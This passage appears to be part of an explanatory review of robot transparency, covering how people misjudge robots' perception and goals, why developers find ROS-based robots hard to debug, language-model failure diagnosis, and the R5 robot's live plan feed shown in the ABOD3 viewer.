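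The more human the robot looked, the less often participants expected it to say that the user had told it to do something. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may be reluctant to treat a human-like robot as a tool, or may find it too eerie to talk to. Either way, a human-like body could lead people to expect the robot to take more initiative than its software allows.

*Exploring Expectation Discrepancy Resulting from Robot Design* gives the example of someone who assumes that a humanoid robot can hold a conversation. If it can't, the person may notice and be disappointed. A person who doesn't notice may trust the robot with something it can't do, which is more dangerous. People make such assumptions quickly and largely automatically, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026).

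People also judge robots by cues other than human-likeness. In *Bot Appétit!* (2025), people in a virtual-reality kitchen considered how they would work with robots of different shapes, and a robot's size appeared to be linked to how competent they thought it was. The robots were motionless props, so participants could judge them only by their bodies. An owner who sees a robot fail every day has better evidence, so first impressions may matter less to them.

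### What has the robot perceived?

Observers also cannot tell what a robot has detected. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke define the problem as the difficulty of judging what a robot knows, or wrongly believes, about its surroundings, and they consider it significant and unique in social robotics. Explanations depend on solving it, because "I stopped for the box" makes little sense to someone who doesn't know whether the robot can detect boxes. In *Do You See what I See?* (2020), they had already reported experiments with 155 participants on people's ability to track what robots know.

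People can usually judge what another person can see because they know roughly what human eyes can do. Someone facing a cup in good light, for example, can probably see it. A robot, however, may have a camera on its arm, a distance sensor that sweeps at ankle height and nothing that detects glass. Its software may also fail to track an object that its camera has recorded, as happened with the legs of the woman trapped under the Cruise robotaxi.

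The coffee robot shows that visible sensors can mislead people. Its setup included four cameras and a microphone. Two cameras and the microphone recorded visitors for the researchers, the third camera detected when someone approached, and the fourth detected hands reaching into the robot's workspace. According to Stiber and colleagues' description, none of these checked whether there was a coffee capsule in the machine. On one occasion the robot dropped the capsule on the floor. Although a visitor had already pointed out that it would not make coffee without a capsule, the robot made the movements for loading one, closed the machine and brewed a cup of hot water.

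That visitor could see the capsule on the floor and the cameras around the robot. Anyone who assumed that the cameras served the same purpose as human eyes would have expected the robot to pick the capsule up. *Bot Appétit!* proposes the related hypothesis that people infer what a robot can sense from what its body seems able to do. For example, they may assume that a robot with a hand can find things to grasp. The study was meant to generate this hypothesis, not to test it.

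Designers can make some sensor limits visible, for instance by marking the robot's field of view in augmented reality, as in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025). But the marking only shows people where the robot could see something. The software can still mistake a dark rug in the middle of that area for a drop.

### Fiction and the surroundings

People often form ideas about robots before they meet one. Wortham and Theodorou think that many non-specialists get their model of a robot's mind from science fiction, although they present no measurements of its influence. Hinds found that staff in the hospital study began to make sense of the robot while they were preparing for its arrival. They drew on ideas about themselves and their organisation, acted on those ideas in front of colleagues, and then justified their actions. These justifications encouraged them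 to repeat the actions, so an early guess could become a settled view of the robot.

Job roles may also matter. *Robots, Gender & Sensemaking* (Siino and Hinds, 2005) examined how the separation of men's and women's work affected workers' understanding of a mobile robot. Two employees could interpret the same robot's turn in a corridor differently if one had heard that it would save them walking and the other had heard that it would replace them.

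In public places, people have less time to prepare but plenty of cues. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), Bu, Fischer and Ju put two robotic trash barrels in a large public space, analysed 274 encounters on video and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. People responded to the general idea of such a robot as well as to what the barrels did. Somebody who dislikes the idea of robots replacing cleaners may therefore misread a barrel that only needs to get past. Observers of the R5 robot at Bath also guessed wrong about what it was doing.

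People in a group can build explanations of a robot's behavior together. Visitors who used the coffee robot in a group discussed what caused its errors. Their remarks added some detail about 96% of the errors, compared with 15% for people on their own. One visitor suggested that the robot had "probably detected that there was nothing there". Discussion pools people's observations, but it can also spread a wrong guess, because nobody in the group can see the software's state.

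### Measuring the mismatch

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) tried to calculate the gap between how a person thinks a robot learns and how it actually learns, instead of relying on self-ratings. In the study, 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. In each round, a participant chose three tokens and typed what they were trying to teach, but the robot learned only from the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it "unique colours".

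A language model matched the typed intention to the list of concepts that the robot could learn. The mismatch score for a round was

*S* = 1 − *m* / *n*

where *n* is the number of concepts the robot learned and *m* is the number of those that the person had meant to teach. If the robot learned nothing, *S* was set to 1. Someone who wanted to teach "large" but presented three small tokens scored 1, a complete mismatch. Someone who wanted to teach unique colours and presented a blue, a red and a yellow token scored 0.

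The formula doesn't fit one of the paper's examples. A participant tries to teach both unique shapes and unique colours, but two of the tokens have the same shape, so the robot learns only about colours. The participant intended the one concept it learned, so the formula makes *S* equal to 0. The paper gives 0.5, which comes from dividing by the number of concepts the participant intended. Dividing by that number seems more useful, because the score then reflects the concept the robot did not learn.

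Richter and colleagues gave one group of 50 people feedback based on the mismatch score, told a second group only whether the robot had learned anything, and gave a third group neither kind of feedback. The groups averaged 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88 out of 13 points for teaching. The first group clearly outscored the third. Its lead over the second was barely significant in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction, and would not have been significant in a two-sided test.

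The mismatch group taught the robot better but did not feel they understood it better. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, they averaged 2.06 on a five-point scale, slightly below the other groups. Perhaps the feedback steered people away from bad lessons without showing them why the lessons were bad, or perhaps they had learned more than they realised. The teaching score can't show which, because it is based only on how well results matched intentions, and someone could pick the right tokens while misunderstanding how the robot learns.

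### Predicting success and failure

An owner may not care how a robot works as long as they can tell whether it will drop a vase. Such predictions are especially difficult with robot foundation models, large trained networks that people can ask to do many tasks, including untested ones. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied which information helps. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. The participants considered 16 tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator.

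Before each task, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information, or none at all:

- the robot's estimated success rate on the task;
- its most likely way of failing;
- its past success rate on a similar task;
- a past failure on a similar task.

They rated their confidence and then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the outcome at random, with the chance of success matching the robot's real success rate.

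Only the estimated success rate improved predictions. Participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. The real success rates averaged about 66%, so predicting success every time would have been more accurate. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because Sheidlower and colleagues didn't ask them for yes-or-no predictions. They inferred these from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure. They also give no accuracy figure for people who did not see the estimate, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

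The estimates were more accurate than a real owner could expect, because the researchers took actual success rates from the evaluations and presented them as the robot's own forecasts. Robots can't yet forecast their success on new tasks this reliably. Even with accurate numbers, people were somewhat overconfident. When they gave the highest confidence rating, the average success rate was only about 76%.

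Descriptions of failures did not improve predictions, although most participants found them useful. An owner who knows that a robot tends to drop things still cannot predict whether it will drop a vase today, but can stand close enough to catch it. Participants also noticed that they did not know what the robot could perceive, and asked for information about its abilities, including whether it could identify colours and detect motion.

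Owners who use a robot's past success to predict how it will do on a similar task also have to judge which tasks are similar. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* warns that people may assume that a robot that grasps objects reliably will also hand them over safely. This would usually be a fair assumption about a person. Nineteen of Sheidlower and colleagues' participants said that the usefulness of past data depended on how similar the tasks were, but people can't reliably judge from human experience which tasks are similar for a robot.

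### When "it wants to reach the door" stops working

Describing a robot as if it had a mind is not always a mistake. An owner who thinks "it wants to reach the door" can predict that the robot will steer round a chair and carry on towards the door, without knowing anything about route planning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. For a robot with planning software, the description is also roughly true of the mechanism, since the software stores the door as its goal and selects movements that bring the robot closer to it.

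People can misread a robot when they say it "wants" something and then expect everything else the word implies about a person. Someone who wants to get through a shut door will try the handle, knock or look for another way in. A robot can do these things only if its software provides for them. Moxi was meant to deliver supplies but needed help with lift buttons. Someone who thought "it wants to go upstairs" would have been right to expect Moxi to go to the lift, but wrong to expect it to get in without help.

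The description also fails when the robot's estimate of the world differs from the observer's. If the medicine robot mistakes a rug for a drop, it stops short of the door even though the door is still its goal. The owner can predict this if she assumes that the robot wants to reach the door but thinks there is a hole in the floor. This description is still mind-like and works well, but she needs information about the sensor reading to arrive at it.

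A robot may also switch goals, as when R5 stops roaming to protect its motors. An observer who thinks R5 wants to explore would not expect it to stop halfway up a slope. People have competing goals too, but usually familiar ones such as hunger or fear. Few observers would guess that R5 stopped because of a limit on motor current.

Descriptions that credit a robot with thoughts about people's thoughts are even less reliable. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) argues that robots act mainly on beliefs about their surroundings and have no working theory of mind, the ability to represent what somebody else believes. Suppose a robot moves a woman's glasses from a table while she is out of the room. A considerate person would realise that she still thinks they are there and would tell her. The robot's software may hold the new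 position of the glasses but nothing about what she believes. If she expects the robot to mention the move because "it knows I'll be looking for them", she may search the table while the robot says nothing.

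## Why do developers struggle to understand robots they built?

Unlike nurses and hallway visitors, developers know which sensors the robot has, can read its source code, and don't attribute its behavior to likes and dislikes. They can still be unable to tell why it stopped in a hallway. The code sets out everything the robot might do, but the developer needs to know which parts of it just ran, and on what data. With most software, a programmer can find out by running the program again with the same input and following it step by step. This works poorly on a robot, because the same input rarely comes twice and the surroundings keep changing while the programmer steps through the code.

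### Many programs in one machine

A robot usually runs many programs at once, and developers often connect them with the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source collection of tools and libraries. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana (2025), in *ROS Help Desk*, cite an estimate that 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained at least one ROS package. Each ROS program, or node, does one job, such as reading the laser scanner or planning a route. Nodes publish messages on named channels, or topics, and every node that subscribes to a topic receives its messages. When a message arrives, the receiving node runs a piece of code called a callback.

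This design makes it easy to swap one scanner or planner for another, but it also lets some errors occur without any warning. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scanner that publishes on a topic named "laser_scan" while the mapping node subscribes to "scan", so the mapping node never receives any data. An engineer could check the calculations in both programs line by line and find nothing wrong.

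Other faults depend on timing, such as race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. Chen and colleagues describe one in Navigation2, a ROS package for steering mobile robots. When a new map arrived, the node that estimates the robot's position freed the memory holding the old one. The node crashed only if a laser scan arrived at the same moment, because a second callback then tried to read the old map.

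Message timing varies with how busy the processor and the network are, so two runs of the same software always differ slightly. Sensor noise adds to the variation. A laser scanner measures a slightly different distance to the same wall each time, so the robot steers slightly differently and takes its next readings from a different place.

Intermittent faults make it hard to know whether a repair has worked. Suppose a race condition crashes one run in 50. A developer changes the code, and the next 50 runs finish without crashing. If the change did nothing, the chance of 50 clean runs would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. She would need about 150 clean runs to lower that chance to 5%, and on a physical robot somebody may have to reset the scene after each one.

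Developers can record a robot's messages and replay them to give the software the same input again. But the recording doesn't change with the software's output, so if the corrected software steers left, the replayed scans still come from the original path on the right.

### Where the fault shows and where it lies

Chen and colleagues studied what goes wrong between a robot's components. They searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten open-source ROS projects and confirmed by hand that 364 concerned interactions among programs or between the software and the robot's hardware or surroundings. They then analysed a random sample of 121.

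| Where the interaction failed | Bugs | What the robot did | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between programs | 83 | Its planned turns were too tight | A setting that the user had switched off still entered the calculation |
| Between software and hardware | 18 | Its gripper turned left instead of moving sideways | One joint had a different speed limit and held up the others |
| Between robot and surroundings | 20 | It hesitated for a long time in front of an obstacle | An error in its decision logic kept it from recalculating the route every second |

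In each of these examples, the symptom suggests a fault in the wrong part of the robot. Someone who watched the robot hesitate would probably check the obstacle sensor or the motors first, but neither caused the hesitation.

Timing problems were less common than their reputation might suggest. Poor synchronisation, which includes race conditions, caused 12 of the 121 bugs, while mistakes in setting up and connecting nodes, such as mismatched topic names, caused 23. Chen and colleagues could determine the effect of 86 bugs, and 27 of those crashed the software. A crash gives the developer somewhere to start looking. Another 16 left the robot with wrong information about itself or its surroundings, which it might act on for some time before anyone noticed.

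The sample probably leaves out some of the worst cases. Chen and colleagues excluded bugs without a fix and bugs they could not fully understand, so a race condition that nobody managed to reproduce would not appear in their counts. They also didn't measure how long developers took to find each cause. The study is good evidence that robot faults often lie between components, but it can't show how much harder that makes diagnosis.

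### Pausing the code does not pause the world

A debugger lets a programmer stop a program at a chosen line and inspect its variables. This works for a word processor because nothing else changes while it is paused. But if a developer pauses one node of a moving robot, the other nodes keep running, messages go out of date, people keep walking about, and the motors may continue with their last command.

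Wienke and Wrede (2017), in *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, report a case of this last kind that did not involve a debugger. A robot's main program ended when someone closed the window it was running in, but a part it had started separately kept sending old wheel speeds to the motors. The robot, which normally avoided obstacles by itself, drove erratically and was likely to hit something.

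An online survey in January 2015 received 61 complete answers, mostly from university researchers, so the results describe how research groups worked about a decade ago. Respondents used simple methods most: printing values to the screen, reading log files and running simulations. They used debuggers less often. One respondent explained that the standard tools are often little help in a system with many communicating processes.

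Some of the faults they described would be hard to find with any tool. One respondent had a display window that crashed every time it opened, but never in the debugger. Another had a robot that used outdated data because of a timing mismatch. To discover this, the respondent had to read several log files in parallel and compare the data one program had sent with the data another had used.

A third respondent's robot had an arm and a hand that ran on separate computers with unsynchronised clocks. On the screen, the fingers moved while the arm stayed still, although both were actually moving. A display of a robot's internal state can mislead the robot's developers if its timestamps are wrong.

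The survey also contains evidence against treating robots as a special case. When Wienke and Wrede asked for a typical bug, 10 of the 21 answers described basic programming errors, such as memory leaks, which occur in all kinds of software. Wienke and Wrede suggest that programming languages with automatic memory management could prevent many of them. One team ran its debugging tools only on a desktop computer, where the fault didn't occur, and found the bug by accident. More transparency might have helped the team, but so would running the tools on the robot.

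### What a log entry is worth

Suppose a developer finds the medicine robot standing still in the hallway. She considers three possible causes: an obstacle, software waiting for a late message from the laser scanner, or a motor that has cut out. From experience, she puts their chances at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (illustrative numbers). The robot stands equally still in all three cases, so she learns no more from watching it than the owner would.

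Then she opens the log and finds an entry for the route planner waiting too long for a scan. If a late message caused the stop, the chance of such an entry is 0.9. If either of the other causes did, the chance is 0.05, since a brief, unrelated delay could also have occurred. For each cause, she multiplies the starting chance by the chance of the entry, then divides the result by the sum of the three products, 0.305.

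| Cause | Chance at the start | Chance of the entry under this cause | Product | Chance if she finds the entry | Chance if she finds no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Late message | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Motor cut-out | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

This one warning raises the probability that a late message caused the stop from 0.3 to about 0.89, because the warning rarely appears for other reasons. If the software also printed it in half of all stops with other causes, the probability would rise only to about 0.44. Developers who log everything can therefore end up with logs that help them little.

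The last column applies only if somebody wrote code to log late messages, in which case a log without the entry makes a late message unlikely. Without that code, the entry can't appear whatever the cause, so the chances stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Developers have to choose what to log before they know what will go wrong, and a surprising fault is often one that nobody thought to log. Showing the robot's decisions as they happen, as the plan viewer ABOD3 does, reduces this problem for the parts of the software the viewer covers.

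Even with the entry, the developer has to find out why the message was late. The processor may have been overloaded or the network congested, and to check each possibility the developer has to repeat the same reasoning with different evidence.

### When several robots disagree

Debugging gets harder still when robots work as a team. Bae, Rossi and colleagues (2020) spent a year with engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews*. The engineers' robots divide tasks among themselves without a central controller. Each robot stores data about itself and the others, such as battery levels and radio links, uses it to calculate the best plan for the whole team, and then carries out its own part.

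The robots' plans fit together as long as every robot has the same data. If a weak radio link leaves one of them with old data, two robots may do the same task, or none may do it. An engineer who examines the robots one at a time may find that each followed its own data correctly, because the fault is visible only when someone compares the robots.

Bae and colleagues photographed a session in which three people debugged three robots using 15 terminal windows on two large screens. In such sessions, each engineer monitored one robot by eye and called out the values to the others.

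Bae and colleagues built a display that makes the comparison automatically. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the value that robot *i* stores for some property of robot *j*, such as its battery level. The display marks a disagreement wherever

*x*ᵢⱼ ≠ *x*ⱼⱼ

where *x*ⱼⱼ is the value that robot *j* stores for itself. For ten robots, this means 90 comparisons for each property. The method assumes that every robot has the best information about its own state. If a robot's battery gauge is faulty and it sends the wrong reading to the other nine, all ten values match and the display shows perfect agreement.

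Twelve roboticists tried the display on simulated data from ten robots. They rated it easier and faster to use than their usual tools, but Bae and colleagues did not have them do the same tasks with those tools, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Three of the seven roboticists from outside the team behind the task-sharing software misread the display. Two thought some empty squares meant that the base station had failed its navigation tasks, but a base station has no such tasks. The third assumed that a science task completed by one robot counted for all of them.

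Nearly a year of design work had not revealed the problem with the squares, because the core team already knew what the squares meant. Robotics expertise was not enough to read the display correctly without knowledge of this particular system, which an engineer who joins a project late or inherits someone else's code may lack. Ten of the twelve also wanted to know why the software had assigned tasks as it did, which the display didn't show.

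### Can software find the cause?

A language model might read all this data for engineers who struggle with it. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana built ROS Help Desk, an assistant that monitors a robot's log messages and answers questions about them at a beginner, intermediate or expert level. Some errors never appear in the logs, so the assistant also has a separate program that checks the camera and lidar data for anomalies.

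ROS Help Desk's developers tested it on a simulated robot with seven kinds of deliberate fault. Six were dropped, delayed or corrupted data from the lidar or the camera, and the seventh was a crashed node. ROS Help Desk detected all seven. An earlier assistant, ROSA, found only two, even when asked directly whether the data contained an error. The developers attribute much of the difference to ROS Help Desk's monitoring program, which gave the language model a precise description of the fault. They designed that program with such faults in mind, so ROS Help Desk would probably detect a smaller share of faults that nobody had anticipated.

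Finding the cause was much harder. The assistant's reports identified the affected topic 97% of the time, but another language model gave them an average score of only 18% for naming the true cause, and zero for all three camera faults. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana give the low score little weight because the true cause was always their own fault-injection software, which no real robot would contain. That is reasonable, but it means their test can't show how well the assistant would trace a natural fault to its source. Three people who use ROS daily tried the assistant on a single kind of fault and rated it four out of five on average.

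A diagnosis can also fail because the data doesn't contain the answer. Pathak and Krishna (2026) measured this in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* by deliberately causing failures in a simulated robot arm, then training simple classifiers to identify the cause from one kind of data at a time.

When an object slipped from the gripper, the cause was a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier that used the robot's force and gripper readings identified the cause correctly 98.6% of the time. The best image classifier was right about 55% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common cause. Images were much more useful for identifying why the robot couldn't find an object. An image classifier was right 91% of the time about whether the object was hidden, missing, badly lit or called by a name the robot didn't have.

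Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that part of this contrast comes from the simulation. Its images don't show weight or grip force, whereas a real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. They also note that an image classifier's 99.8% score on failures in placing an object was misleading, since it fell to 60.5% from new camera angles. One cause of these failures involved moving the container, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture.

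They then gave the task to six open vision-language models, all small by 2026 standards. Always choosing the most common cause of a slipped object would have been right in 14 of 35 test cases. No model beat that score from images alone. When the models received the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six beat it, with 16 to 19 correct answers, though a difference of a few cases could partly be luck. Those scores are still far below 98.6%. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right, so a developer could not use it to decide which diagnoses to check.

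Whether a robot should act on a diagnosis depends on how often its diagnoses are right. Pathak and Krishna set the cost of a correct repair at 1, a wrong repair at 11 and a question to a person at 3, and assumed that the person answers correctly 80% of the time. If the robot is right 40% of the time, acting alone costs 7.0 on average and asking first costs 5.4. If it is right 80% of the time, acting alone costs 3.0 and asking first costs 4.8. The two options cost the same when the robot is right about 59% of the time. None of the models sensibly adjusted how often it asked when the researchers changed the cost of a question.

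A stronger model did much better from video alone. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 selected frames from two cameras, one on the robot's wrist and one beside the robot, and asked it to name the stage at which each run failed and the underlying cause. Its answers matched human labels for 69 of 80 runs on the first attempt and for 74 within two attempts. The camera had shifted slightly in four of the remaining six runs, and the lighting had changed in the other two.

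Yu and colleagues used these diagnoses to decide which situations to recreate in simulation when retraining the robot. The retrained robot succeeded 90% of the time under the conditions that had caused failures, compared with 77.5% when they varied the simulated scenes broadly instead.

This result conflicts with Pathak and Krishna's less than it seems to. GPT-5.5 was told from the start that each run had failed, and it chose from preset labels, many of which describe visible things such as lighting, clutter or an object's position. Human annotators supplied the correct answers, whereas Pathak and Krishna had created the causes themselves. If an object slips and both the annotator and the model attribute the slip to a smooth surface, the answer counts as correct even if the real cause was a weak grip. On a public set of robot failures, the best GPT model that Yu and colleagues tried reached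 nearly 70% without special adaptation.

### What automated diagnosis needs from the robot

A camera can't show every cause of a robot's problems. To find the others, a diagnostic tool needs data from inside the robot, which someone must have built the robot to provide. Video diagnosis is still the strongest argument for doing without built-in transparency, because a camera beside the robot needs no access to its software.

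*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much this matters. In this system, a language model writes a program for a robot, runs it, looks for the cause of any failure and repairs the code. An "execution engine" records each step in perception, planning and control, including its inputs, its outputs and the camera images from just before and after.

In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a radio from a table but never got close enough. The record showed that perception had worked, because it had returned a position for the radio, but that calls to the navigation function kept returning planning errors. A developer who had only the video might well have suspected the robot's vision. The model checked the navigation targets and found that they were too close to the table, inside the margin the robot keeps to avoid collisions. It rewrote the program to try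 approaching from other directions, and the robot picked up the radio.

Adding the engine raised Claude Opus 4.6's average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%. The detailed records don't account for the whole gain, because the engine also lets the model test its repairs by running them. With the engine, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached 96% to 99% on the same tasks. A stronger model may work from sparser records, but it can't recover a force reading that was never recorded.

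Automated diagnosis thus leaves engineers less data to read themselves, but makes it more important that the robot records the right data. Engineers also have to check the diagnosis, because a model can misinterpret a log. The log itself may be wrong too, since robots sometimes report success after failing. If engineers can open the underlying record, they can check a proposed cause the way Lu and colleagues' model checked the navigation targets. ASPIRE can provide such a record because its programs call separate functions for perception, planning and control, which an end-to-end neural network does not.

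## How can a robot show its decisions as it runs?

A robot can report its decisions as it makes them, so that nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. R5, the small tracked robot at the University of Bath, does this while it searches a space for people, as a robot might in a collapsed building or a cold store. It sends out a transparency feed, a live stream of messages about which parts of its plan are running. Viewer software on a computer or phone turns the messages into a picture.

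### Six drives and one winner

Instinct, the planning software on R5, goes through the robot's reactive plan several times a second. In each cycle, it checks which drives meet their release conditions and gives control to the eligible drive with the highest priority. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson explain in *Instinct* (2019) that only one drive can be active in any cycle. An interrupted drive can resume where it stopped if its conditions still hold.

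The table lists the drives in the order that Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) give. The priority numbers are illustrative.

| Drive | Priority | When it can run | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 5, rising by 0.1 a second | Near an obstacle, unless R5 is confirming that a person is there | Shuts down for a fixed time |
| Protect Motors | 50 | The motor current reaches a threshold | Stops, signals for help and waits |
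| Moving So Look | 40 | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
| Detect Human | 30 | R5 has travelled far enough since it last confirmed a person, something is close ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Moves about and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | 20 | A corner sensor picks up infrared light reflected from something nearby | Backs up and turns towards the clearer side |
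| Roam | 10 | R5 is not asleep | Drives around and steers away from obstacles ahead |

Sleep comes first in the list, but its priority starts very low and rises over time. A fixed priority would not work, because R5 would never sleep if Sleep always ranked below Roam, which is eligible whenever R5 is awake, and would shut down at the first obstacle if Sleep always ranked first. With the numbers in the table, Sleep overtakes Roam after 50 seconds and Emergency Avoid after 150. A drive for recharging a battery could work the same way, outranking only minor tasks at half charge and everything else at 10%.

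The smallest steps in the plan are single actions, such as turning by a stored angle. Each action returns "success", "failure" or "in progress". A slow turn returns "in progress" immediately, so the planner does not have to wait for it to finish, and R5 can interrupt the turn when a more urgent drive becomes eligible.

### From the plan to the feed

Instinct produces the feed with six callbacks, pieces of code that each run when a certain kind of event occurs in the plan. Five report that a plan element is executing, has succeeded, has failed, has hit an error or is still in progress. The sixth reports sensor checks. On R5, each callback writes a line of text and sends it over WiFi to a server program on a laptop, which saves it. Every message includes the time in milliseconds since the start of the run, so a viewer can later line up the messages with a video of the robot.

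R5's processor board has only eight kilobytes of working memory. To save space, the planner refers to each plan element by a one-byte number, which limits a plan to 255 elements. The server replaces the numbers with the names the designer typed into a diagram of the plan.

Reporting takes time as well as memory. When every element reports every event, the planner can run at 20 cycles a second, and with less reporting it can reach 40. The Bath researchers generally ran R5 at eight cycles a second, so the planner had time for full reporting. Engineers can also send commands to the robot over the WiFi link to change the plan or the amount of reporting while it runs. Wortham (2016) published the planner's code as open source and later added a way to change a drive's priority mid-run.

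### Three minutes with R5

The run below uses the illustrative priorities from the table above. The times and message wording are also made up, but the messages contain only the kinds of information that the callbacks provide. The third column lists the winning drive first.

| Time | Situation | Eligible drives | What an onlooker sees | What the feed contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Open floor, head already scanning | Roam (10) | R5 drives forward, turning its head | Roam: in progress |
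| 0:30 | A wall near one corner of the robot | Emergency Avoid (20), Roam (10), Sleep (8) | R5 backs up and turns | Corner sensor: obstacle. Emergency Avoid: executing. Reverse: success |
| 0:40 | A visitor's legs ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Detect Human (30), Roam (10) | R5 moves about and flashes its lights for two minutes | Heat sensor: active. Detect Human: in progress |
| 2:50 | The visitor has left, open floor | Roam (10) | R5 drives forward, turning its head | Roam: in progress |
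| 3:00 | The same wall as before | Sleep (23), Emergency Avoid (20), Roam (10) | R5 stops and stays where it is | Near obstacle: yes. Sleep: executing |

R5 reaches the same wall twice but behaves differently the second time, because by then Sleep has a higher priority than Emergency Avoid. Sleep's priority was already high enough ten seconds earlier, but R5 kept driving because it was too far from any obstacle to park safely. The obstacle sensor worked both times, though someone without the feed might conclude that it had failed by the second.

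A visitor could also easily mistake the lights for a greeting. Their purpose is to get the person to move around in front of the robot, which keeps triggering the heat sensor and so confirms that someone is there.

The table omits the Moving So Look drive because it would have finished before the run begins. When R5 first sets off with its head still, it selects this drive, which starts the scan and is then no longer eligible. At eight cycles a second, that can take an eighth of a second.

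The developers found the feed useful for debugging. R5 sometimes hit obstacles it should have avoided, and they could not easily reproduce the collisions. By watching the robot and the live trace together when a collision happened, they quickly found that two drives were interfering with each other. This is the developers' own account of one fault, and they did not compare debugging with and without the feed.

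### Elements that glow and fade

The raw feed runs too fast for anyone to read, so ABOD3, the Bath group's viewer, draws the plan as a tree and lights up each element when the planner uses it. In two experiments, people who saw this display understood R5 better than people who did not.

An element glows more brightly the more often the planner has used it recently, then fades over an interval that the user sets. The fading keeps short events such as Moving So Look visible after they have ended. It also helps with race conditions. Rotsidis and colleagues explain that when two elements keep triggering and cancelling each other, both show up in the display. A long fade keeps short events visible but also leaves old elements lit beside the one that is active now.

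ABOD3 needs a computer and a screen, which few people have with them when they meet a robot. The phone version, ABOD3-AR, uses augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a live camera picture. The user draws a yellow rectangle around the robot on the phone's screen. Software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and draws the robot's plan beside it. Several phones can connect to the server at once.

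Phone screens are small, so ABOD3-AR leaves out much of what the computer version displays. The server filters out low-level messages, and the opening view shows only high-level elements, with the drives listed in order of priority. Tapping a drive opens the steps beneath it and hides the other drives. Developers can also choose to see the server's messages as plain text. A visitor can see from the opening view that R5 is avoiding something, but has to tap to see how.

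The app supports only robots that run Instinct. Its developers tried one tracking method that used so much memory that the app crashed on older phones, so they chose a lighter one that stores a single description of the robot's appearance.

### What to show, and how much

The designer of such a viewer has to decide what information is relevant, how detailed it should be and how to present it. Theodorou and colleagues cite a field study in which people without technical training neither understood nor remembered information about sensor inputs, although they could grasp basic ideas about machine learning. But a developer calibrating R5's corner sensors needs to see their readings.

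The right level of detail depends on the user, the robot and its purpose. The owner of a medicine robot might want a progress bar for a delivery, while a technician wants to see each step. For a swarm of small robots, a designer might show averages for the whole group. Theodorou and colleagues recommend ready-made views that users can adjust. This is sensible, but a person whose robot has just stopped may not know which hidden branch to open.

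They favor showing the plan as a picture because sound alone can't keep up with thousands of events a minute. They knew of no study that had compared visual and spoken presentation. Six years later, *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (2023) still called for comparative experiments. Of the 71 papers it reviewed, 49 used visuals, 20 used speech and six used touch, such as a sleeve on a robot arm that inflates to show how certain the robot is. Only about a third of the papers measured whether people understood the robot, so the popularity of visuals is weak evidence that they work best.

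### Speech and overlays

The channels also differ in what they can convey. The table compares five of them, using the example of the medicine robot that stops because it mistakes a dark rug for a drop in the floor.

| Channel | What the owner could learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan viewer | The rule against driving off edges is active | She needs a screen and has to learn to read the plan |
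| Speech | The robot has stopped for a drop | Each message takes seconds, and noise can drown it out |
| Overlay | Where on the floor the robot has placed the drop | She needs a display that tracks the robot's position |
| Difference-based explanation | The robot's record of the floor differs from what she knows | The robot needs records that a language model can interpret |
| Legible motion | Which room the robot was heading for before it stopped | The robot takes a longer path |

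A robot can announce its decisions aloud, so that everyone within earshot can hear them, including people whose hands or eyes are busy. Wortham and Rogers (2017) tested this approach in *The Muttering Robot*, for situations where a screen is impractical. Hearing the robot announce its choice of behavior improved people's understanding about as much as a display did.

A spoken remark such as "I'm backing away from a wall" takes about two seconds, in which R5's planner completes 16 cycles. The software therefore has to leave out most events, and the designer has to choose which ones it mentions. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* tested explanations from a robot that handled clothes. Participants rated the robot most transparent when it gave short explanations in real time, and second most transparent when it gave detailed explanations whenever the plan changed.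 These ratings measure perceived transparency, not how accurately people understood the robot. The difference matters especially for speech, because Wortham warns in *Using Other Minds* that people may be easier to deceive with a talking robot than with a silent one.

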